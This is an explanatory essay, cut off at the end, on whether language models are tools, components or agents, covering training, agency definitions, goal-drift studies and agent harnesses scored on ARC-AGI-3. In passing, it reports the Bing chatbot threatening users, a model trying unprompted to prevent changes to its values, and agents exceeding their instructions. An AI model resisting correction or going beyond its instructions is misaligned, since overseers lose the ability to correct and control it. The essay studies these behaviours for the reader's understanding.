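# AI models as tools, components or agents, and their distance from general agency

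## What are a model, a tool, an agent and AGI?

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and now often images and sound, and then train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. These models answer questions, write software and operate computers. Researchers disagree about whether a language model is a tool, one part of an agent that nobody has built yet, or already an agent. Much of the disagreement comes from people using a few words in different senses, and some comes from facts about how a model works.

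### How developers make a model

A neural network is a series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Text enters as numbers, each layer transforms them, and a prediction comes out. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, and training consists of adjusting the weights.

Training starts with prediction. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a model that, after "The study found that", might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men" and 3% on "students", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "participants",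 the penalty is about 2.5. If the model had put 50% on it, the penalty would have been about 0.7. The procedure shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is already in the text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The weights come to encode facts, grammar and programming languages because these help with prediction.

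What comes out is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably do anything else. Give it a quiz question and it may carry on with more quiz questions, presumably because that is how pages of quiz questions go on. So developers train it again, usually in three steps:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model practises on examples of instructions with good replies.
- In preference tuning, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.
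- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems that a program can check, for instance by running tests on the code it wrote. Whatever led to success becomes more likely.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes these training steps as teaching form, taste and judgment. Reinforcement learning matters most for agency because it can reward a whole chain of actions, such as several web searches that end in a correct answer, rather than only a single reply.

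### What happens when someone uses it

Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, even when a user corrects the model's mistakes in conversation. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, but its training data stopped at the end of September 2024, as Barolo notes, so its weights contained no information about the months in between. Developers can change the weights by training the model further, then release the result as a new version.

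Anything newer has to come in through the context window, the limited amount of text and other input that a model can consider at once. The window is limited because the model compares each token in it with the others, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Windows have still grown. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the company's current models. That is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's user lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

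A window of that size still fills up, because each new turn of a conversation sends the whole conversation through the model again. The model itself retains nothing between turns, so any continuity comes from the text. Some products write notes during one conversation and insert them at the start of the next, so a customer who once mentioned a preference for aisle seats doesn't have to repeat it. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Context windows* reports that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens in the window grows.

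A model produces its output one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Because each new token depends on the text so far, a model can work through a problem in writing before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it. A model without this intermediate reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer, while a model that reasoned first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly chose the coffee bean.

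GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and links to other applications. Much of what people see an AI do comes from the system as a whole.

### Tool, component, agent

"Agent" is the hardest of these terms to define. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no widely accepted definition and traces the confusion back to the term's first uses in computer science in the 1970s. OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own process and tool use. An older and very broad definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors.

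Tools, components and agents differ in who sets the goal, who chooses the next action and who reacts to the result. A tool produces an output when asked, while a person chooses the goal and the actions. A component does one job inside a larger system, which sets its task and uses its output. An agent chooses actions to pursue a goal and adjusts them to what happens.

| | Who sets the goal? | Who chooses the next action? | Who reacts to the result? |
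|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A person | A person | A person |
| Component | The larger system | The larger system | The larger system |
| Agent | Usually a person | The agent | The agent |

A model is used as a tool when it answers a request and leaves the next steps to the person. For example, if someone asks for a three-day itinerary for Lisbon, the model writes one using what it learned in training about geography, transport and food, then stops. The person decides whether the plan is good, finds on an airline's website that the flight is full, and works out what to do, perhaps by asking the model another question.

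A travel company might instead use the same model as a component of its booking program. A customer types "somewhere warm in early March, under 600 euros". The program sends that sentence to the model with an instruction to turn it into dates, a price limit and a list of airports. The program then runs the search, ranks the offers and takes the payment. If a flight is full, the program's own rules bring up the next one without involving the model.

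A model connected to a web browser and a calendar becomes an agent when it is given a goal and works out the steps itself. For example, the goal might be three days in Lisbon in early March for under 600 euros. The agent looks up flights, finds the cheap one full and tries another airport. The new flight lands after the hotel's front desk closes, so the agent changes the hotel and fills in the forms. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools available to agents, makes the same distinction between models and agents in finance, where a language model can provide information about investment strategies, while an agent can carry out the trades.

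The weights could be identical in all three cases, so the three words describe how a network is set up more than the network itself. In the third case, the booking agent consists of a model and a program around it (a harness), so the model is a component of the agent. Two people may therefore be describing the same set-up when one calls the model an agent and the other calls it part of one.

The borders between these categories are not sharp. A chatbot that runs one web search before it replies has chosen an action and reacted to the result, if only for a few seconds. Lassiter and Bent observe that people apply the word "agent" to systems that merely call tools, systems that pursue an objective over many steps and systems that adapt over time. These quite different abilities each need their own tests.

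### Autonomy and generality

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. A thermostat has some autonomy, because it senses the temperature and switches the heating on and off unattended, but it has no generality. It minimally passes the test above for an agent, since it acts towards a goal and adjusts to what happens. A question-answering model is close to the reverse, since it can answer questions about law, cookery and calculus but does nothing until someone enters a prompt.

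*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates systems on both scales from 0 to 5. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 and 2. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, gets 2 and 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools gets 3 and 3. These ratings are the two researchers' judgments, not measurements, and the systems are old. But the systems clearly rank differently on the two scales, since the car needs the least help of the four and has a narrower range than either language model.

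Developers also partly choose how autonomous an agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that capability need not change between levels, it keeps the same model, tools and request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

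When the user is an operator, they plan the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan, the two divide the tasks, and the user can take over any of them. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the work itself, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user has less to do as an approver, and even less as an observer.

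Having more tools does not make a system more autonomous by this definition. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background, and another that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask for feedback. The calculator agent is the more autonomous of the two.

Commercial products tend to sit in the middle. In its announcement of a recent model, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes a system that fills in routine gaps itself and proceeds on sensible assumptions if the user does not answer a question, but waits for the user on consequential decisions. A booking agent built this way would pick the airport but ask before paying. It would stop at the payment page because it was designed to, so the stop is weak evidence of how far the model could have got alone.

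### AGI and general agency

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and a workable definition is an AI that can do or learn roughly as wide a range of tasks as a person can. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper divides this into ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, reading and writing, working memory and long-term memory storage, and weights each at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models have had several successors, so these totals are out of date. The breakdown is still instructive, because both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories, while GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics.

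The definition leaves out physical skills. It also does not require autonomy, so a system could meet it and still do nothing until someone asked it a question. Other accounts include autonomy. In a 2025 conversation summarised by TWiT, a podcast network, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, described AI companies' goal as a combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy. Such differences in definition explain some of the disagreement over how close AGI is.

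General agency is a separate idea, meaning the ability to pursue goals over long periods in unfamiliar, open-ended settings while learning along the way. A 2023 definition by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reproduce, covers part of this. It describes systems whose actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period "without their behavior having been specified in advance", but it does not require them to learn.

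Booking a trip to Lisbon takes agency but not general agency, because the task is short, familiar and easy to check. Running a small travel business for a year would come much closer to requiring general agency. Suppliers fail, customers want things they can't describe, and the owner has to learn which hotels lose reservations and remember it the following spring. An AI might do well on many separate tests and still run such a business badly.

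### Three positions

People who see present models as tools point to their passivity. Today's systems mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something", in Aguirre's words. But Aguirre uses the term "tool" broadly. The essay *Keep the Future Human* defines "Tool AI" as AI that people can control and use, as opposed to a rival or a replacement, and it counts some autonomous but narrow systems among the least problematic kinds. Tools in that sense can include agents as defined above, because Aguirre cares about who stays in control rather than who picks the next action.

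Others hold that a language model is one part of an agent that does not exist yet. On this view, the model supplies perception, speech and general knowledge, and other components will have to supply lasting memory, learning from experience and the ability to predict what actions lead to.

The remaining camp holds that agents already exist, because a current model given a goal, a browser and a way to see the results of its actions chooses and corrects its own steps, which is enough to meet the definition.

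The same weights can serve in all three roles, so examples like the Lisbon trip cannot show which of these positions is right, but the positions do lead to different predictions. If models are essentially tools, their work should fail soon after a person stops guiding it. If they are components, some failures, especially in memory and learning, should persist however good the surrounding program becomes. If they are already agents, better models and programs of the present kind should be able to handle longer and vaguer tasks without any new kind of machinery.

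## Does a language model pursue goals, or does it only predict text?

People who call a language model a tool often argue that developers trained it to predict text, that it produces nothing until someone enters a prompt, and that it stops when the text ends. If it sounds as if it wants something, they say, it is writing the words of a character who would. These claims fitted the models of 2022 quite well, but they fit less well now that developers also train models by reinforcement learning to complete tasks.

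### Prediction and role-play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a hidden passage comes before the user's first message to a chatbot. It introduces a helpful assistant, usually with some sample conversation. The network continues this text as it would any other, by producing what such an assistant would plausibly say next. If the conversation turns melodramatic, the character may too. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and declared its love to others. The network could have drawn on the many rejected lovers and rogue computers in its training text, so there was no need to suppose that the network itself was angry or in love.

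Shanahan and colleagues' best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot told to do the same doesn't settle on an object and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's character works the same way. Many characters are consistent with the text so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

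They therefore distinguish between a simulator and the characters it simulates, an idea they credit to a writer known as Janus. The simulator is the base model plus the procedure that picks tokens. A character can appear to have beliefs and aims, but the simulator has none. In a story about a burglar and a detective, the same network writes both parts and has no goal of its own about whether the burglar escapes.

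This is a strong argument about base models, and Shanahan and colleagues explicitly limit it to them. Reinforcement learning adds a training standard besides likelihood in human text. If training rewards code that passes tests, the model becomes more likely to write code that passes, whether or not a human programmer would have written it.

One reply, from the essay *Janus Simulators*, is that a model can only simulate, so rewards only change which characters it plays. Punishing it for playing bad characters teaches it to play good ones, until it plays a single helpful assistant. That may well be right about a chatbot's personality, but it matters less for what the model can do. If a network always plays the same competent programmer and the software works, calling it role-play doesn't change what we should predict about the software. Shanahan and colleagues similarly concede that once role-play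 has real effects, for instance through email, the difference between acting for oneself and playing someone who does starts to look moot. They also note that a chatbot playing twenty questions could commit to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue.

The network does stop between prompts, and it calculates nothing until the next one. But how long it stops depends on how people run it, since a program can feed its results back in and keep restarting it for hours. Stopping between jobs also doesn't rule out pursuing a goal during a job, as a freelancer does who works only when a client sends one.

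People can also see goals where there are none. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* describes a hypothetical model that produces a good explanation of a formula. People copy the explanation into papers and blogs, these become training data for the next model, and training then reinforces the calculation that produced the explanation. No step requires the model to want anything, even though the explanation spreads as if something had promoted it.

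### What counts as an agent

The most lenient test is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has a goal if assuming so helps people predict its behaviour. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses this as a minimum. A chess program passes because supposing that it wants to capture the queen helps people predict its moves, whereas nobody predicts a pocket calculator better by supposing that it wants to get sums right. Dung thinks that a large base model passes too, with accurate text prediction as its goal. A model acting in a loop passes more convincingly. Anyone who knows that the Lisbon booking agent is looking for a trip under 600 euros can guess that it will try another airport when the flight is full.

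A system can also produce a useful result by accident. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. In one of its examples, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. It should now choose left, because it will probably slip to the right. If the mouse knows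 about the change and switches to left for this reason, it was choosing its direction in order to get the cheese.

A thermostat fails this test, although it passed the looser one above. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still turns the cooler on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained network, because its behaviour no longer adapts once the weights are fixed.

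A language model with fixed weights can still adapt through its context window, so this test doesn't necessarily rule out nearly every model in use. If a browsing agent reads that two buttons have swapped functions, or presses one and gets the wrong page, it can press the other. A model in a loop can therefore pass the test for changes it can observe. A bare model relies on the prompt to describe the change and gets no feedback on whether its answer worked.

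*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this test. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. The model mostly adapted to whether the key was useful. The researchers suspect it still sometimes went for the key because it had learned from its training text that keys in games are worth having.

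They also trained a probe, a small second network, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity, and it identified about 70% of squares correctly. The model's moves made sense on this reconstructed map 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 58% were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the maze and not from a failure to pursue the goal. Another probe predicted the next move with 66% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. These results are evidence that the model represents where it is and what it will do next. They don't establish that these representations cause the moves, because the researchers could not reliably change the model's behaviour by editing them.

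Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, counts a system as a minimal agent if it learns instrumental behaviour, which means doing some things for the sake of what they make possible later. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from pictures labelled with the right answer, and its guesses had no influence on which picture came next. When a program learned Atari games by reinforcement learning, its moves changed what appeared on the screen. A move that scored nothing could be the only route to a high score, so the program had to learn instrumental behaviour.

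The Atari program's learning rule explains how this comes about. For every situation s and action a, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect. After acting, it receives a reward R, finds itself in a new situation s′, and adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where a′ is the best action in the new situation and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose that opening a drawer earns nothing and taking the coin inside earns 10. With all estimates at zero, only taking the coin gains value at first. Once its estimate has reached 10, and if γ is 0.9, the adjustment for opening the drawer is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Opening the drawer now looks worthwhile too, and the credit can pass back to still earlier actions.

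Pre-training a language model is more like training AlexNet, because the model's guess doesn't alter the text that follows. On Butlin's account, a base model is therefore not an agent. A model that earned rewards for whole chains of actions has a much stronger claim to being one, even if its developers used a different learning rule. Butlin would also count the Atari program as an agent, because it learned to act for later rewards. Kenton and colleagues would not, because with its weights fixed it would keep pressing the same buttons if someone rewired the controls.

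Dung describes a system along five dimensions instead of looking for a single dividing line. Dung's own remarks mostly concern language models without added tools. The last column applies the same dimensions to a model that acts, sees the result and acts again.

| Dimension | What it involves | Model answering a prompt | Model acting in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states despite disturbances | Minimal: predicting text | Clearer: completing the task |
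| Autonomy | Starting activity unprompted and, at high levels, relying on learning | Lacking | Partial: someone starts it, then it continues alone |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a person in between | Lacking | Present where it controls software or machines |
| Planning | Making decisions that build on one another over time | Severely limited if nothing carries over between conversations | Depends on the model and its memory |
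| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Autonomy and efficacy change the most between the last two columns, and neither requires different weights.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) sets a stricter standard and concludes that language models are not autonomous agents. Its example of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium continually produces its own parts and the membrane around them, which makes it a distinct individual. It has norms of its own because it can die, which makes some conditions good or bad for it. It is also the source of its own interactions, since it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings to stay alive. A language model does not produce itself through its activity, and its goals come from outside. It is only partly the source of its interactions, because a prompt starts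 them.

Barandiaran and Almendros think that memory, planning and tools don't solve this. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and gets by with notes and photographs. Such aids may help a model behave like an agent, but they don't give it anything to lose. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that philosophers who define the mind by information processing can comfortably call the same model an agent. Their own standard concerns whether a system has a stake in the outcome. It gives little guidance on whether a machine can run a business for a year, since a bacterium meets the standard but couldn't run a business.

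### Do models use all their abilities?

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't apply itself. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and abilities for a given goal, and measure it as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

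Suppose random choices would produce a 15 cm tower, the model's abilities would allow an 18 cm tower, and the model builds a 17 cm one. Its score is 2/3. A weak model can score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in a simulated world of three to five blocks, with 30 runs per set-up. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a good estimate required several. To gauge a model's capability, the researchers first asked it only to estimate a block's height. They then simulated the towers it would have built with estimates of that quality and compared them with the towers it actually built.

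No model scored as fully goal-directed on this task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

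On a task that required planning and then building two towers of similar height, the two leading models scored very high even though neither built the towers perfectly, so the measure captures something other than skill. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. But the tests took place in a small toy world, the models are now old, and the study excluded reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies. Some of the apparent laziness may also come from training, if developers rewarded short answers and quick completion.

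### Do agents keep the goal they were given?

An agent that works for a long time also has to keep the same goal. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having four models manage a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The model then received news articles and emails that pressured it towards the opposite goal but didn't order it to switch. The drift score was the fall in the share of money invested in stocks that suited the original goal. If a model put 80% of its money into such stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2.

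Drift was large when the instructions simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that this was the model's only goal and that it should ignore the other goal.

Even those firmer instructions were often not enough when the model had to pursue profit as a temporary means and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading for profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of which followed more than 90,000 tokens of earlier trading. It was occasionally slow to sell the stocks it already held.

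To find the cause, the researchers replaced the trading history with one token repeated to the same length. The models drifted much less, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main problem. When the researchers instead replaced the model's own past replies with nonsense, performance got worse as the nonsense accumulated. They conclude that models tend to copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. We would expect this from the prediction argument, since the natural continuation of a long record of buying oil stocks is another such purchase.

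Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, the models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then gave them the history of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, and let them take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, and in a longer version with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others identified the right goal and bought the right new stocks, but failed to sell the old ones.

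The newer models were much better at keeping a goal, but earlier text still influenced them. How much this matters seems to depend on the task. In a second simulation, the models ordered the queue in an emergency room, and most recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. They ran only five simulations per condition in the emergency room test and ten in the trading test, and every choice was between two clearly opposed goals, which is rare in real work.

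### Given goals and goals of one's own

In all of these experiments, the goal came from a prompt. This is a large part of why Barandiaran and Almendros do not consider such systems autonomous agents. Dung similarly suggests that real independence from outside control requires having one's own goals, and considers cats highly autonomous partly because they acquire new preferences during their lives.

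General agency doesn't obviously require this. An architect can work to a client's brief, and a manager can run a hotel for its owners, for years and in circumstances that nobody foresaw. But they have to set intermediate goals themselves. An architect asked to design a library, for example, may decide to have the soil tested first. An agent also needs to set such goals, and to drop each one once it has served its purpose. Arike and colleagues designed their change of goal partly to look for early signs of a means, such as making money, turning into a permanent aim.

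Instructions also don't cover every situation, and in some settings, such as the test ARC-AGI-3, the system has to infer the goal itself. An AI running a travel business for a year would face choices that the owner never mentioned, and it would probably fall back on habits from training. There is a hint of this in the emergency-room simulation, where the model was told to put insured patients first and then pressured to put the sickest first. If a model gave in, the researchers would have counted this as drift, but it might also have been acting on values that its developers had trained into it. In the trading simulation, too, messages that appealed to being helpful or avoiding harm worked better than blunt demands for a change.

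It is unclear whether such habits amount to goals of the model's own. Arike and colleagues cite experiments in which a model sometimes tried to prevent changes to its values without being prompted to, which they take as a sign that models may have goals beyond those in the prompt. Neither their study nor Everitt and colleagues' study tested for such goals. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately make some models less agentic.

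Developers disclosed in 2026 that agents had exceeded their instructions. Experts quoted by Reuters, as summarised by Kagi News (2026), did not see this as a sign that machines were developing a will of their own. Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, worried instead that autonomous systems could pursue their assigned goals in unexpected ways. To pursue a goal faithfully, a system must therefore also respect limits that the person who set the goal assumed but did not write down.

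## How does a surrounding program turn a model into an agent?

In the Lisbon booking agent, the harness is the program that feeds text to the model, carries out the actions the model writes down, and runs the model again on the results. The details of the harness greatly affect how well the agent performs. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, the same model scored 63% with one harness and almost 100% with another.

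### The loop

An agent of this kind repeats six steps:

1. The harness puts together an observation. For the booking agent, this is the goal, a list of available tools with instructions for using them, and the text of the web page that is open.
2. The model reasons, usually in a part of its output that the user doesn't see. It might write that the cheapest flight is full, but that another airport could keep the trip under 600 euros.
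3. The model chooses an action by writing a tool call, which is a short piece of text in a fixed format. This one might contain the name of a flight-search tool, two airports and a date.
4. The harness recognises the format, runs the search and gets a result, such as a list of flights or an error message.
5. The harness updates the agent's memory, in the simplest case by adding the tool call and its result to the text that the model will see next.
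6. The harness checks whether it is time to stop. If not, the cycle starts again.

The model doesn't interact directly with the airline's website, so the harness determines what the agent can do. Without a payment tool, the agent can't pay, even if the model writes that it has paid.

The loop ends when the model writes a special action declaring the job finished, the harness enforces a limit on steps, time or money, or a person interrupts. Limits matter because a model may keep clicking the same broken button, and every round costs money.

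An early form of this loop is *ReAct* (2022), by Yao and colleagues. Earlier methods had a model either reason or act, whereas ReAct treats a thought as one more kind of action. If A is the set of actions available in the world and L is the set of possible pieces of language, the model chooses from A ∪ L, the two sets combined. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), which uses the method, spells out the difference. A thought â changes nothing in the outside world and only extends the context c:

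c(t+1) = (c(t), â(t))

An action a, such as a search, also brings back an observation o, so the context grows by both:

c(t+1) = (c(t), a(t), o(t))

The model's next choice depends on everything in c. One version for answering questions has just three outside actions: searching for an entry, looking up a phrase, and finishing with an answer, which serves as the stopping rule.

ReAct relied mainly on prompts. People wrote out a few solved tasks, with their thoughts next to their actions, and the model continued the pattern. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that performance on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, depended on how closely the solved examples resembled the new task and not, as ReAct's inventors believed, on mixing thoughts with actions. Even using synonyms in the examples could affect the results. This is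 a serious objection to teaching a model the loop through a prompt, but it applies less to current agents, because developers now train models to reason and call tools in this way.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is useful for studying harnesses because its non-profit maker, ARC Prize, has published results for the same models with different harnesses. The test consists of 135 small video games without instructions. ARC Prize has released 25 publicly, uses another 55 (the semi-private set) to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition.

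According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, select a cell or undo a move. Nothing changes until the player acts. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and they assume only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and bounce off each other. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. To rule out lucky wins, the designers checked that a million random moves did not beat any level after the first.

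The test covers four abilities. A player has to find out what the controls do by trying them (exploration), work out rules that predict what will happen (modelling), decide what would count as winning (goal-setting), and find and carry out a series of moves that wins, changing the plan when something unexpected happens (planning and execution). Most tests of agents leave out goal-setting because they state the goal.

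ARC Prize tested its candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, with ten people per game. Half of all attempts took less than 7.4 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first encounter with it. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game was solved by some people, not that a typical person solves them all.

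The score measures how few actions a player needs. For each level, h is the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level, and a is the number the AI took. The level score is

(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it gets 25%. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason as long as it likes before each one. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An AI that completes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions on each of them, it scores 10%.

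People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline, so a score of 100% is a higher standard than it sounds. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games.

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4% and GPT-5.4 with 0.2%. Two newer models did no better that spring. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 records of their play and attributed the low scores to the models. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified within six moves that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out how to use both to paint the target picture. GPT-5.5 misidentified another game as Breakout, an old arcade game. In a third game, Opus 4.7 beat the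 first level in 37 moves using a wrong explanation of what clicking did, and kept using it on the second level, where it no longer worked.

The models did make these mistakes, but some of them are what one would expect from a player who keeps forgetting what happened earlier, and the harness was making the models forget.

### What the harness lets a model remember

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. The score was surprisingly low for a model that had settled an open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

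First, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past keypresses and brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

Second, the harness used rolling truncation, dropping the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history held at most about 42 frames. On the sixth level of one public game, people needed about 50 actions. An AI could therefore lose its record of the start of a level before reaching the end, and players usually learn what the controls do at the start of a game.

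OpenAI changed both with retained reasoning, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history along with its actions, and compaction, which replaces the history with a summary when it gets too long. The booking agent's forty pages of search results might become a paragraph listing the airports it has tried, the hotel it has reserved and the money it has left. The summary loses details, but a good one keeps early discoveries that truncation would have deleted.

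With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before every move. It also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

OpenAI was testing its own model, and it reported only the combined effect of the two changes, so their separate effects are unclear. But neither change gives the model any information about the games. Both are ordinary settings that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the official harness had put the model in a situation that was rare in its training.

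François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objected to harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if any customer can use them. He conceded that comparisons between companies are less fair when each uses its own settings, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were clear.

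The prompt also affected how much a model could remember. The original prompt told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn, so they could leave themselves notes. In June 2026, ARC Prize changed the wording to invite such notes explicitly, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. It did not retest earlier models, so scores from that spring are not strictly comparable with later ones. Still, Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% with the new prompt, so inviting notes didn't help much if the model was weak at the games.

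### One model in two harnesses

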